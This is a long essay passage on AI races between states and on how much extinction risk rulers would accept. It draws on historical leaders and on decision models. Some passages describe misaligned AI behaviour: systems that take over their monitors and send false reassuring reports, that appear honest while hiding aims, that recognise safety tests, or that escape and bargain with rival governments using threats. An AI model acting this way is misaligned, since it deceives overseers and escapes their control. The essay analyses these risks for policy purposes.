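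### The argument for a common interest

Almost any political or religious programme needs living people. Communists want workers to live under communism, nationalists want their nation to flourish, and missionaries want converts. If a superintelligence killed everyone, all of these programmes would fail. So it seems even bitter enemies should agree that extinction is the worst possible outcome, worse than a victory for the other side.

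Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think nobody currently knows how to control a superintelligence, so it wouldn't matter which country built it. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Soares said everybody therefore shares a "common interest in not racing to be the first to lose control". The host, Jon Bateman, contrasted this with climate change, which might benefit a country like Russia a little by thawing its ports.

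Supporters of a worldwide AI ban often hear the objection that China would keep building AI anyway. They reply that Chinese leaders don't want to die any more than American leaders do. They argue that both governments would want to stop an asteroid headed for Earth, and would also want to stop an uncontrollable AI if they saw the danger as clearly.

Two governments that agree superintelligence mustn't kill them can still disagree about whom a controllable one should serve, since one may abhor the other's ideal society. Their shared interest in survival is a reason to avoid building something that nobody can control, but not a reason to build anything together.

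It also assumes that loss of control would kill everyone. Soares thinks that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors but a rogue superintelligence wouldn't. A ruler who expected some of his own people to survive, perhaps in bunkers, wouldn't think he was risking extinction. And if the machines kept people alive but permanently powerless, as Amadori and colleagues consider possible, he might take some comfort in knowing that his enemies had lost too.

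The weakest step is from "extinction would end the cause" to "extinction is worse than defeat", because a permanent defeat might end the cause just as completely. In the past, people on the losing side could usually hope for a comeback. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, but it became independent again in 1918. A Polish patriot in 1800 therefore had a good reason to prefer defeat to the end of the world, even if he cared about nothing except Polish independence. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to prevent a comeback permanently. A ruler would then have a reason to prefer defeat to extinction only if he valued something besides his cause that would survive defeat, such as his people's lives or their language, or if he believed that the winner would eventually lose control.

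### Three ways to rank extinction

Suppose a ruler ranks victory first. On the scale used so far, the value of conceding (L) is above 0 if he thinks defeat is better than extinction, 0 if he thinks the two are equally bad, and below 0 if he would rather everyone died than lose. If L is −0.5, for example, he is indifferent between certain extinction and a one-in-three chance of victory with a two-in-three chance of defeat, because 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0.

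We can tell these rulers apart by asking whether each, when about to lose, would concede or take an alternative. In one case, the alternative is an AI project with a 1% chance of victory and a 99% chance of killing everyone. In the other, it is a button that kills everyone.

| How he sees defeat | Desperate project | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Better than extinction (L = 0.3) | refuses | refuses |
| As bad as extinction (L = 0) | accepts | doesn't care |
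| Worse than extinction (L = −0.5) | accepts | presses it |

As long as there is any chance of winning, a ruler who sees nothing of value in defeat (L = 0) behaves just like one who prefers extinction to defeat. Once the race is lost, the ruler who prefers extinction might release the most dangerous system he has. The ruler with an L of 0 has no reason to, and the winner could dissuade him by offering any concession he valued even slightly. But a frontrunner who waits until then to find out which kind of ruler he faces has already been exposed to the risks of the desperate project.

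Fanatics may have a higher L than cynics, contrary to what one might assume. Suppose a fanatic and a cynic are both 80-year-old rulers who expect to live another five years. If either lost the race, the winner would imprison him and govern his country tolerably well under a foreign ideology.

The selfish ruler cares only about his own comfort. If a year in prison is worth a tenth of a year in power to him, his L is 0.1. The ideologue cares only about how his people live over the next five centuries. If he thinks life under the foreign ideology would be 60% as good for them as life under his own party, his L is 0.6, even if he would be imprisoned himself. In the simplest case, where a bid either wins or kills everyone, the selfish ruler would accept a risk of up to 90%. The ideologue would accept only up to 40%, because he values the lives of future generations even under foreign rule, and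 extinction would prevent them.

This depends entirely on the 60%. An ideologue who believes that his people's lives would be worthless under someone else's rule has an L of 0 and is more dangerous than the selfish old man. How strongly a ruler believes in his cause therefore matters less than what he thinks of people who live without it. A nationalist may think that his nation would still be his nation under foreign rule, while a zealot may think that an unbeliever's life is worse than no life at all.

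Some rulers mainly want history to remember them, a motive that is neither purely selfish nor devoted to their people. It also requires that someone survive to remember them. According to *Nazi Minister to Quash Hitler's "Nero Order"*, Joseph Goebbels told a press conference in March 1945 that if the Nazi leaders went down, the German people would go down with them, so gloriously that their defeat would still be at the forefront of world history in a thousand years. He was talking about the destruction of his own country, but he still expected people to be alive to remember it.

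### Hitler's last orders

By mid-March 1945, American troops had crossed the Rhine and Germany's last offensive had failed in Hungary. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that the economy could hold out for only another four to eight weeks and asked him to focus on helping the population survive, according to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. *Hitler's Order of March 19, 1945* instead commanded German forces to destroy all transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use.

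The order gives only military reasons and even mentions recapturing lost territory. The evidence for a darker motive comes from a letter that Speer sent Hitler ten days later. In it, Speer recalled Hitler telling him that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too, and that there was no need to spare what the survivors would require for even a primitive existence. Hitler had said that the survivors would be the less valuable Germans, since the good ones were dead, and that the future belonged to "the stronger eastern nation".

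Speer hedged by adding "unless I have misunderstood you", and his defence used the letter at Nuremberg, where he was on trial for his life. Still, he wrote it less than two weeks after the remarks, to the man who had made them, so he would have gained little by inventing them. If he reported them accurately, Hitler was willing to let his own nation perish. But Hitler saw history as a struggle between peoples, and in telling Speer who had won, he took for granted that the winners would go on living. On April 29, the day before he died, Hitler dictated a political testament predicting that National Socialism would be reborn, which is hard to reconcile with the contempt he had expressed in March for the surviving Germans.

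Speer told the Nuremberg court that Hitler had confused his own fate with that of the German people (Harvard Law School Library, 1946). The historian Ulrich Schlie takes a similar view (CASSIS, *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945*, 2025). A leader who makes this mistake can talk constantly about the nation's future without caring what happens to it after his death. In practice, he resembles the selfish old ruler more than the ideologue who thinks about the next five centuries.

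Hitler had also heard, in a vague form, that science might destroy the planet. In 1942, Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of keeping a nuclear chain reaction under control. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer (1970) recalls in *Inside the Third Reich* that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the earth under his rule might become "a glowing star". Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but said he certainly wouldn't live to see it.

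This is weak evidence that Hitler didn't want the world to end. Speer published the story more than 25 years after these conversations. Hitler was speaking in 1942, when his armies were advancing towards Stalingrad and he could still picture an earth under his rule, so we don't know whether he would have felt the same in the bunker. Germany dropped its bomb project that autumn because the physicists said they would need three or four more years, so he never had to choose. Speer was sure that Hitler would have used atom bombs on England without hesitating.

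The demolition order largely failed. By the end of March, Speer had persuaded Hitler to put him in charge of carrying it out, although Hitler realised Speer would probably obstruct it. The historian Ian Kershaw, quoted by the National WWII Museum, sees this as the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was fading. We shouldn't expect an AI project to fail in the same way. Officials who blow up a bridge know they are destroying something that some of them will soon need, whereas engineers who launch a rushed AI system can tell themselves it will probably work.

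### Mao and half of mankind

On November 18, 1957, Mao Zedong told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and that this estimate was probably too low. Even if half of mankind died, he said, "the other half will still remain". He predicted that imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within 50 or 100 years. The quotation is from *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957). Mao also edited a version of the speech for publication.

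Mao called nuclear war "very scary" and said it would happen only if the imperialists imposed it. He said China had no atomic bomb, only grenades. In the same speech he said the communist countries should use every means to obtain fifteen years of peace, by the end of which he expected the Soviet economy to overtake America's and China's to overtake Britain's. He spent much of the speech trying to persuade nervous allies that the Americans were weaker than they looked. A leader who wants to avoid nuclear blackmail has a reason to claim that nuclear weapons don't frighten him.

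Part of this was bravado, but probably not all of it. The Great Leap Forward, which Mao launched the following year, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese people, so he was capable of pursuing a goal despite an appalling number of deaths. But his reasoning in Moscow doesn't extend to human extinction, because he called the death of half of mankind tolerable on the grounds that the other half would build socialism and have children.

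In January 1955, Mao made a more troubling remark, this time about the end of humanity. He told Finland's ambassador that even if American bombs blew up the whole earth, it would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be a major event for the solar system. But he was describing an American attack, not proposing an attack of his own, and he spoke during a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States was considering using nuclear weapons. After China tested its own bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept a small arsenal for decades. This suggests that Mao ranked extinction as the worst outcome, which fits the common-interest argument.

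Mao's speech shows how a ruler can value human survival highly and still put it in great danger, if he wrongly assumes that any disaster will leave somebody alive. Mao did no calculations to establish that half of mankind would survive, and he was more optimistic than India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, with whom he had argued about it.

### Castro and Khrushchev

In his letter to Nikita Khrushchev of October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro predicted an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thought air strikes were more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He said an invasion would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution.

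Khrushchev understood Castro's letter as a proposal to launch a nuclear war. He rejected it on October 30, after he had agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba. He wrote that a Soviet strike would start a world war, and that the Cubans would fight bravely and perish. He added that "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die", but to lose as little as possible now and win more later. Both men's letters appear in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Khrushchev and Castro, 1962).

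Castro seems to have been willing to sacrifice Cuba. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said Castro told him in 1992 that he had recommended using nuclear weapons and had known that Cuba would be totally destroyed. The Militant, a socialist newspaper, reports that Castro also said in a television interview that year that the Cubans hadn't wanted war but "an honorable solution". These statements are compatible, because he preferred peace with honour to war but may have preferred war to an American occupation.

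There is little sign that Castro was willing to sacrifice everybody. He proposed a Soviet nuclear strike only if the United States invaded Cuba, and he justified it as a way to protect the Soviet Union from an American first strike. He apparently expected socialism to outlive Cuba. He also had little reason to think that a nuclear war would kill all of humanity, since scientists didn't describe nuclear winter until the 1980s. We can't tell from his letter what he would have proposed if he had believed that nobody would survive.

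Khrushchev, a committed communist, made something close to the common-interest argument in his reply. He had a reason to make it, because he was defending an unpopular retreat to an angry ally, but he had also just acted on it. A believer can accept a setback more easily if he expects his side to win eventually, as Khrushchev did. He told Castro that the struggle would go on until one system triumphed worldwide, "and we know that it will be our communist system". If he had thought that the missiles were communism's last chance, he would have needed another reason to back down. A ruler who is about to lose an AI race may well think that the race is his last chance.

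### People who would press the button

None of these leaders clearly wanted to end humanity, but some people do. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres identifies kinds of people who might kill everyone if they had the means. They include apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists who think nature would be better off without us, and extreme negative utilitarians, who think preventing suffering matters so much that it would be right to end all life. Others simply hate humanity. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting, had written that nobody should survive.

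Soares says he has met many people who say that maybe humanity should die, but none who say that maybe your little sister should. He is probably right that most such talk is idle and would stop if the speaker had to picture the victims, but Harris shows that some people mean it.

The clearest examples of extremists who want human extinction are individuals and tiny groups, and heads of state differ from them in ways that should reduce the danger. A politician usually reaches the top by spending decades building an organisation, with lieutenants who expect jobs and pensions from it. Even Pol Pot, whose government killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population, was trying to create a new society for the survivors. A ruler who wanted extinction would also have to hide this from the thousands of people working on his AI project, though he might manage it by making the project look merely careless.

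Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, comes closer to an organised attempt at an apocalypse. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, attracted thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and taught them that Armageddon was coming soon. The cult tried and failed to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. It then made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

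Asahara clearly meant his talk of Armageddon seriously, and the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton titled his 1999 book on the cult *Destroying the World to Save It*. But although Asahara wanted mass death, he taught that his followers would survive and build a new civilisation, so he too needed some people to live. The subway attack itself was probably meant to distract the police, who were about to raid the cult.

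In an AI race, a leader who is certain that his followers will survive when everyone else dies would be almost as dangerous as one who wants human extinction. He wouldn't share an ordinary ruler's fear that a superintelligence might kill everyone, including his own supporters, although a system that had escaped control would have no reason to spare them.

### Heaven and loyal machines

A believer in an afterlife may not think of extinction as the end of everyone. Suppose a ruler believes that the faithful go to paradise when they die, and that if his enemy wins, the next generation will grow up as unbelievers and go to hell. If everyone died today, only today's unbelievers would go to hell, whereas many generations would if the enemy ruled for a thousand years. By this reasoning, he should prefer extinction to defeat out of concern for people's souls.

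Religions that promise an afterlife generally also forbid murder, and many teach that God alone decides when the world will end. A ruler who caused the end himself might expect to go to hell. His view of an AI disaster would therefore depend on his doctrine and on how he interpreted it when he was losing the AI race.

Devout leaders have sometimes accepted bitter outcomes. Iran's Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini promised to fight Iraq until Saddam Hussein fell, and he praised martyrdom throughout the war. In 1988, after eight years and hundreds of thousands of deaths, he accepted a ceasefire with Saddam still in power and compared the decision to drinking poison. He seems to have decided that the Islamic Republic needed to survive.

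Believers can also reinterpret prophecies. The Islamic State named its magazine after Dabiq, a small Syrian town where it expected to fight the great battle of the last days. When rebels backed by Turkey advanced on the town in October 2016, Islamic State fighters put up little resistance, and the group said the battle would come later. But we shouldn't rely on extremists to adapt this way. In November 1978, the American preacher Jim Jones believed that enemies were about to close in on his Peoples Temple in Guyana. He destroyed the movement to avoid losing it, leading more than 900 members to their deaths, about a third of them children. Even his case falls short of a preference for human extinction, because he called the deaths a revolutionary protest, and the rest of the world would be there to hear about it.

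AI raises the newer possibility that a cause might not need people. A dictator might imagine obedient machines enforcing his laws and praising him long after everyone had died. But a system that its makers couldn't control while they were alive is unlikely to carry out their programme after they die. To leave obedient machines behind, the dictator would have to solve the control problem, and then the machines wouldn't have killed everyone against his will.

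Some people would be satisfied with machines that weren't loyal to anyone. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants that would eventually leave us behind. Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) how Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for worrying about human survival. Someone with this view might not count human extinction as a total loss. If he valued his own victory at 1, extinction with machine successors at 0.4, and defeat at 0.3, he would prefer that kind of extinction to defeat.

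Technologists hold these views, but no dictator is known to, and most ideologies that dictators hold are about people. A nationalist cares about one nation and would presumably be appalled if robots replaced its people. That idea would appeal more to someone whose cause was progress or intelligence in general. Such a person would be more likely to lead an AI company than a dictatorship, but his opinion would matter a good deal if a ruler relied on him for advice.

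### Ranking extinction last and risking it anyway

The historical record mostly supports the claim that ideological leaders want humanity to survive, but this shows only that they rank extinction last. How much risk they would accept depends on L, the value they place on losing, on a scale where extinction is 0 and winning is 1. In the simplest case, a ruler with an L of 0.99 should refuse any extinction risk above 1%, while a ruler with an L of 0.01 should accept almost any risk up to 99%. Advocates of the common-interest argument say that nobody wants to die, but that is true of both rulers and doesn't distinguish between them.

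Soares says nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25% chance of collapsing, and nobody should accept those odds for civilisation, even if the other 75% is utopia. But he observes that people working on AI give figures like this and carry on. Presumably neither Musk nor Sam Altman wants humanity to die out, though Bateman says both warned about AI and then built it, on the grounds that somebody else would if they didn't.

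Heads of government have also knowingly taken large risks. John F. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the president later put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war over Cuba at "between one out of three and even". Kennedy was talking about war rather than extinction, and he may not have had those odds in mind when he ordered the blockade. But he was an elected leader with young children and no apocalyptic beliefs, and he thought leaving the missiles in place was bad enough to justify a serious risk of nuclear war. Khrushchev, who told Castro that communists didn't struggle in order to die, had created the crisis by secretly sending the missiles to Cuba.

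A shared fear of extinction can even encourage risk-taking. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both rank a crash last, so each has a reason to keep going in the hope that the other will swerve.

Suppose two rulers are racing to build superintelligence, and each values winning at 1, losing or conceding at 0.5, and extinction at 0. If both press on, there is a 40% chance of extinction, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. Pressing on against a determined rival is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so each would concede if he were sure that the other wouldn't. But if the rival concedes, the ruler who pressed on can slow down, finish safely and get 1. If the rival concedes with probability p, pressing on is worth p + 0.45(1 − p), which is more than 0.5 when p is above about 9%. Each ruler knows that the other is desperate to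 avoid extinction, so each could easily think the other's chance of conceding is higher than that, and if both think so, both will press on.

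## Whether rulers believe the danger is real

In a game of chicken, a driver swerves out of fear only if he thinks he could crash. Likewise, a ruler may want humanity to survive as much as anyone does and still rush his AI project because he thinks it is very unlikely to kill everybody.

Suppose a ruler's bid would either win the race or cause extinction, his rival's project is safe, and his L is 0.8. If the true risk of extinction is 30%, his bid is worth 0.7, less than the 0.8 he would get by conceding, so he should concede. But if he believes the risk is 2%, he values the bid at 0.98 and makes it.

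The same mistake would change the decision of any ruler whose L is between 0.7 and 0.98. A ruler whose L is below 0.7 would gamble even if he knew the true risk. Misjudging the risk therefore matters most for rulers who could tolerate defeat fairly well, such as a secure dictator or the leader of a party that expects to stay in power. These rulers look like safe rivals if we consider only what they want.

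Nobody knows the true figure. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though that is far from predicting extinction. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, estimated the chance of something closer to extinction in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put the chance of AI forcibly overthrowing the world's governments at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. A ruler who settles on 2% can find respectable scientists who agree with him. The worry is that the way evidence reaches him would lead him to settle on 2% whatever the evidence was.

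### How bad news gets lost on the way up

People rarely bring bad news to a ruler who might kill them for it. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe called a version of this problem the dictator's dilemma: the more a ruler frightens his subjects, the less he can find out about what they really think of him. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%, which would turn 3% growth into about 4%. But a government can publish false figures and keep accurate ones for itself, so the overstatement doesn't prove that the rulers were fooled.

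Mao seems to have been fooled, at least for a time, by false harvest reports during the Great Leap Forward. Officials competed to report miraculous harvests in 1958, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took its share based on the inflated reports and left peasants too little to eat. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views. The famine lasted about two more years.

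A ruler can badly underestimate the danger without anybody telling him a big lie. Suppose the engineers on an AI project put the risk of extinction at 30%, and their manager, who doesn't want to seem alarmist, reports 15%. If three more officials each halve the figure before passing it on, the ruler hears just under 2%.

A ruler may also hire the wrong person to run the project. If one scientist tells him that the work is dangerous and will take four years, and another says that it is safe and will take two, the second is the obvious choice for a ruler who is losing a race. That scientist may be sincere, but he got the job because he underestimates the danger. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem between countries, the "unilateralist's curse", in which several countries disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one decides what happens to everybody.

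In the Soviet nuclear industry, secrecy and professional pride kept knowledge of a technical danger from people who needed it. In 1983, tests at a new reactor in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. The designers didn't fix the fault before the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. Chernobyl used the same kind of reactor, and its operators didn't know how dangerous the fault was when they pressed the shutdown button.

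The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could leave an autocrat worse informed, even though he might hope it would give him the honest reports his officials won't. A system that learns from data produced by frightened people will reproduce their evasions, and he may trust it more because it is a machine. For example, if police look for dissidents wherever a program sends them, they will find most of their dissidents there, and the program will seem to have been right.

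Shulman is more hopeful. Talking to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he used the start of the Covid pandemic as an example. Officials in Wuhan may have held back news of the virus because a panic could have hurt their careers. If they and Beijing had both trusted the same honest AI adviser, it could have forecast how much an uncontrolled outbreak would damage the party, and local officials who followed its advice would have had an excuse if blamed.

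An AI adviser can help a ruler judge the danger only if it is honest. Shulman raises this difficulty himself, saying that nobody should simply trust ChatGPT's advice on how to regulate the company that made it. The problem is worst when the ruler asks whether AI is dangerous, because a system with goals of its own would have a reason to say no. Shulman told Patel that AI systems which had secretly taken over the computers supervising them could keep sending their makers false reports that all was well. An autocrat would then be getting false reassurance from his AI as well as flattery from his ministers.

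### Democracies misjudge risks too

Three months before Chernobyl, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had recommended a delay because of the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, found that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so its managers had underestimated the risk by a factor of more than a thousand. That is a far larger error than mistaking a 30% risk for 2%, which a ruler could do by being wrong by a factor of fifteen.

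The two countries differed more in how they responded afterward. Feynman published his criticism within five months, and NASA didn't fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years. Soviet officials mostly blamed Chernobyl's operators at first and took years to acknowledge how much the reactor's design had contributed. Democracies are probably better at learning from a disaster in public, but that wouldn't help if the first AI disaster killed everyone.

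Rulers also sometimes have trouble recognizing a danger that is already present. Shulman reminded Wiblin that in early 2020 America's public health agency botched its own Covid test while preventing anyone else from using theirs. He also expects politicians to choose the experts they like. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but Hinton thinks AI could destroy humanity and LeCun has generally dismissed the idea. A security official who cares only about outpacing foreign rivals, whether in Washington or Beijing, has a reason to promote LeCun's view.

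Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They note that in early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting office set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, including most of the government's AI staff.

### Fear of a machine that won't obey

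There is a good argument that autocrats should worry more than elected leaders about losing control of AI. Elected leaders are used to courts and newspapers they can't command, while autocrats have spent their careers getting rid of anything that could act without their permission. A superintelligence would be the most capable subordinate they had ever had. Since 2023, China's regulators have required companies offering chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese government already worries about what a chatbot might say about Tiananmen Square, so it shouldn't find it hard to imagine an AI disobeying it.

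Engineers can usually train or filter a chatbot until it avoids forbidden subjects, which might wrongly persuade a ruler that they can make any AI obey. Shulman points out that training rewards a system for appearing honest and friendly, so a system with hidden aims would learn to appear that way too. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have done.

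Wanting to control AI also doesn't guarantee being able to. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even the strictest authoritarian government is no better able than a democracy to hold autonomous AI to account, just as it can't stop polluted air from crossing its borders. His argument is mainly about law, which works by threatening people with punishment, and punishment doesn't deter software. It leaves out an autocrat's power to have soldiers switch off a data centre without asking a judge, though the autocrat would still have to know that this was necessary.

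Rulers who value control have sometimes handed much of it to machines. The Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed the "dead hand", to launch a nuclear counterattack if an American strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still made the final decision. Rendall and colleagues call the system a precedent for automating launch decisions and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Soviet leaders evidently feared an American first strike more than a malfunction, and the ruler of a country falling behind in AI could make a similar judgement.

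### Evidence that both sides can see

Shulman told Patel that taking a few years over the most dangerous stage, instead of a few months, would be a clear win for everyone if it averted a 10% chance of catastrophe. An important reason governments might not slow down is that people sometimes fail to notice a real risk. He is therefore enthusiastic about experiments that could expose bad behaviour in advance, such as giving an AI that seems well behaved a chance to seize control of its own reward signal.

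If researchers discovered that a leading model planned to take over the world given the chance, each government would have a stronger reason to be careful. Each would also know that its rival had seen the same evidence, so even without knowing the rival's intentions, it would be more confident that the rival would be careful too.

The RAND model of two evenly matched countries shows how much this could help. With the figures used earlier, a country gains 0.32 by accelerating and avoids the harm from a catastrophe, c, only if both countries are careful. It should therefore be careful when p × c is above 0.32, where p is the probability that its rival will be careful. When c is 0.4, the country has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful. If new evidence raises c to 0.5, that threshold falls to 64%, and the country can be surer than before because its rival has seen the evidence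 too.

Such evidence may be hard to get. Researchers can't give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world to see whether it would, so they must use simulations or smaller temptations, and a capable system might recognise the test. Shulman compares the problem with climate change, where scientists took decades to reach a firm consensus and governments have still done less than they should. A ruler in the last stages of an AI race might have only months.

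The evidence could also backfire. If it convinced the laggard that the frontrunner's project had a 30% chance of killing everyone, conceding would look less safe and he would have more reason to gamble on his own project. He would hold back only if he believed that his system had the same fault and that the frontrunner would respond to the evidence by slowing down.

Shulman expects cooperation to get harder again once safety work starts to succeed. Dangerous behaviour would disappear from most tests and turn up only occasionally in new ones. When the risk is down to 1% or 0.1%, he says, people "round that to zero" and go ahead. A ruler who treats 1% as nothing will gamble even if he only slightly prefers winning to losing. But these small risks would add up if the world kept building new systems.

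This seems to contradict Kahneman and Tversky, whose respondents usually preferred a small certain loss to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large one. The results may differ because their respondents were given the exact odds. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had people learn the odds by trying each option repeatedly, and these people gave rare events too little weight. A ruler whose engineers have launched ten systems without a disaster is also learning from experience, so Shulman's prediction probably fits him better.

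### An offer to the side that is behind

A misaligned AI might also approach a losing ruler. Shulman imagines a system that has escaped its makers in the United States and contacts the leaders of North Korea, Russia or China. It asks for server farms, and for workers to build robots that it would control. In return it offers technology that would let their countries catch up, starting with something they can check immediately. It adds that another government may accept if they refuse.

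Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be stupid enough to agree, though he thought the AI might get round this by posing as a human group. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had no wish to harm humanity and would treat its partners well afterwards, which wouldn't be totally unbelievable. It could also threaten a leader's life. He cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the people who overthrew the Aztec empire were local enemies of the Aztecs allied with a small Spanish force. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too.

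The offer would matter most to a ruler who is too far behind to compete. In the earlier calculation, a ruler with an L of 0.2 and a 10% chance of winning had nothing to gain from a bid, even if it carried no risk of extinction. If an escaped AI could raise his chance to 50%, the highest risk he should accept would rise from zero to about 65%. He might know that the AI was dangerous and still make the mistake of trusting its promises, even though he had no way of checking the ones that mattered.

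### What Chinese leaders have said and done

For several years, China's government has talked about the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2023, its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council against letting AI become a runaway horse. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a framework that listed the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize power from humans. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

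Some of the scientists who share this concern have done well. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing, has signed warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, and in 2024 Xi sent him a letter praising his work. His case suggests that bringing a dictator bad news about AI doesn't always get a scientist into trouble. A harder test would be whether a scientist could safely tell Xi that China's own leading project had to stop.

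Xi's words are weaker evidence of his beliefs than they look. "Human control" can mean the party's control over what a chatbot says or officers' control over weapons, as well as keeping an AI system from escaping. A country that is behind also gains if the country ahead slows down, so it has a reason to call for caution even if it isn't worried. And China's published rules have mostly dealt with content and services offered to the public, which are the parts of AI that threaten the party's authority today. Still, Chinese officials have described loss of control in more detail than they likely would if they considered it science fiction. Xi has probably heard the argument that AI could escape human control, but nobody outside his circle knows whether he puts the risk at 2% or 30%.

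### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) examines the story that China is racing the United States for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some presumably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and benefit if the government decides to compete.

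Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet appear to be racing. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and nothing in China's public statements or behavior that suggests it wants to reach superintelligence first. China's leading companies have published many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be unusual for a secret weapons project. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

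The opposing case relies partly on what Chinese companies say they want. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough behind to believe that it can catch up. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an all-out effort once Beijing understood what superintelligence could do, so the lack of one today doesn't refute him.

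Ó hÉigeartaigh has the stronger argument about the present. The companies' ambitions are real, but Western companies have announced the same ones, and a company's plans are not a state's. The evidence is weaker on what Xi would do if he became convinced he was about to lose. A secret programme might leave few public traces, although one large enough to compete would need enormous numbers of chips.

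American behaviour could settle the matter. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. They saw signs that Washington wasn't consistently racing either, because it had loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips. That became less reassuring on November 16, 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times. China's government objected.

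### Putin's two views of AI

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He also said that AI carried threats that were hard to predict and that he wouldn't want any one country to have a monopoly. In an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024, he said that nobody could stop AI research, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder. He expected countries to agree on rules once they recognised the threat from uncontrolled development, as they had with nuclear weapons.

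Putin has said he believes in both the prize and, more vaguely, the danger. But he spoke of the agreement as something for later, and he didn't offer to limit anything himself. Russia is also much too far behind to win a race on its own, so he is more likely to buy a stolen model, or accept an offer of the kind Shulman describes, than to build superintelligence.

The invasion of Ukraine gives some reason to doubt that Putin gets good advice. Three days before it began, he held a televised meeting at which his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, stammered while Putin pressed him to state his support plainly. A month into the war, American and British officials said Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him how badly it was going. Both governments were helping Ukraine and had a reason to embarrass him, but Russian forces had clearly prepared for a much easier war than they faced.

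### The US-China dialogue

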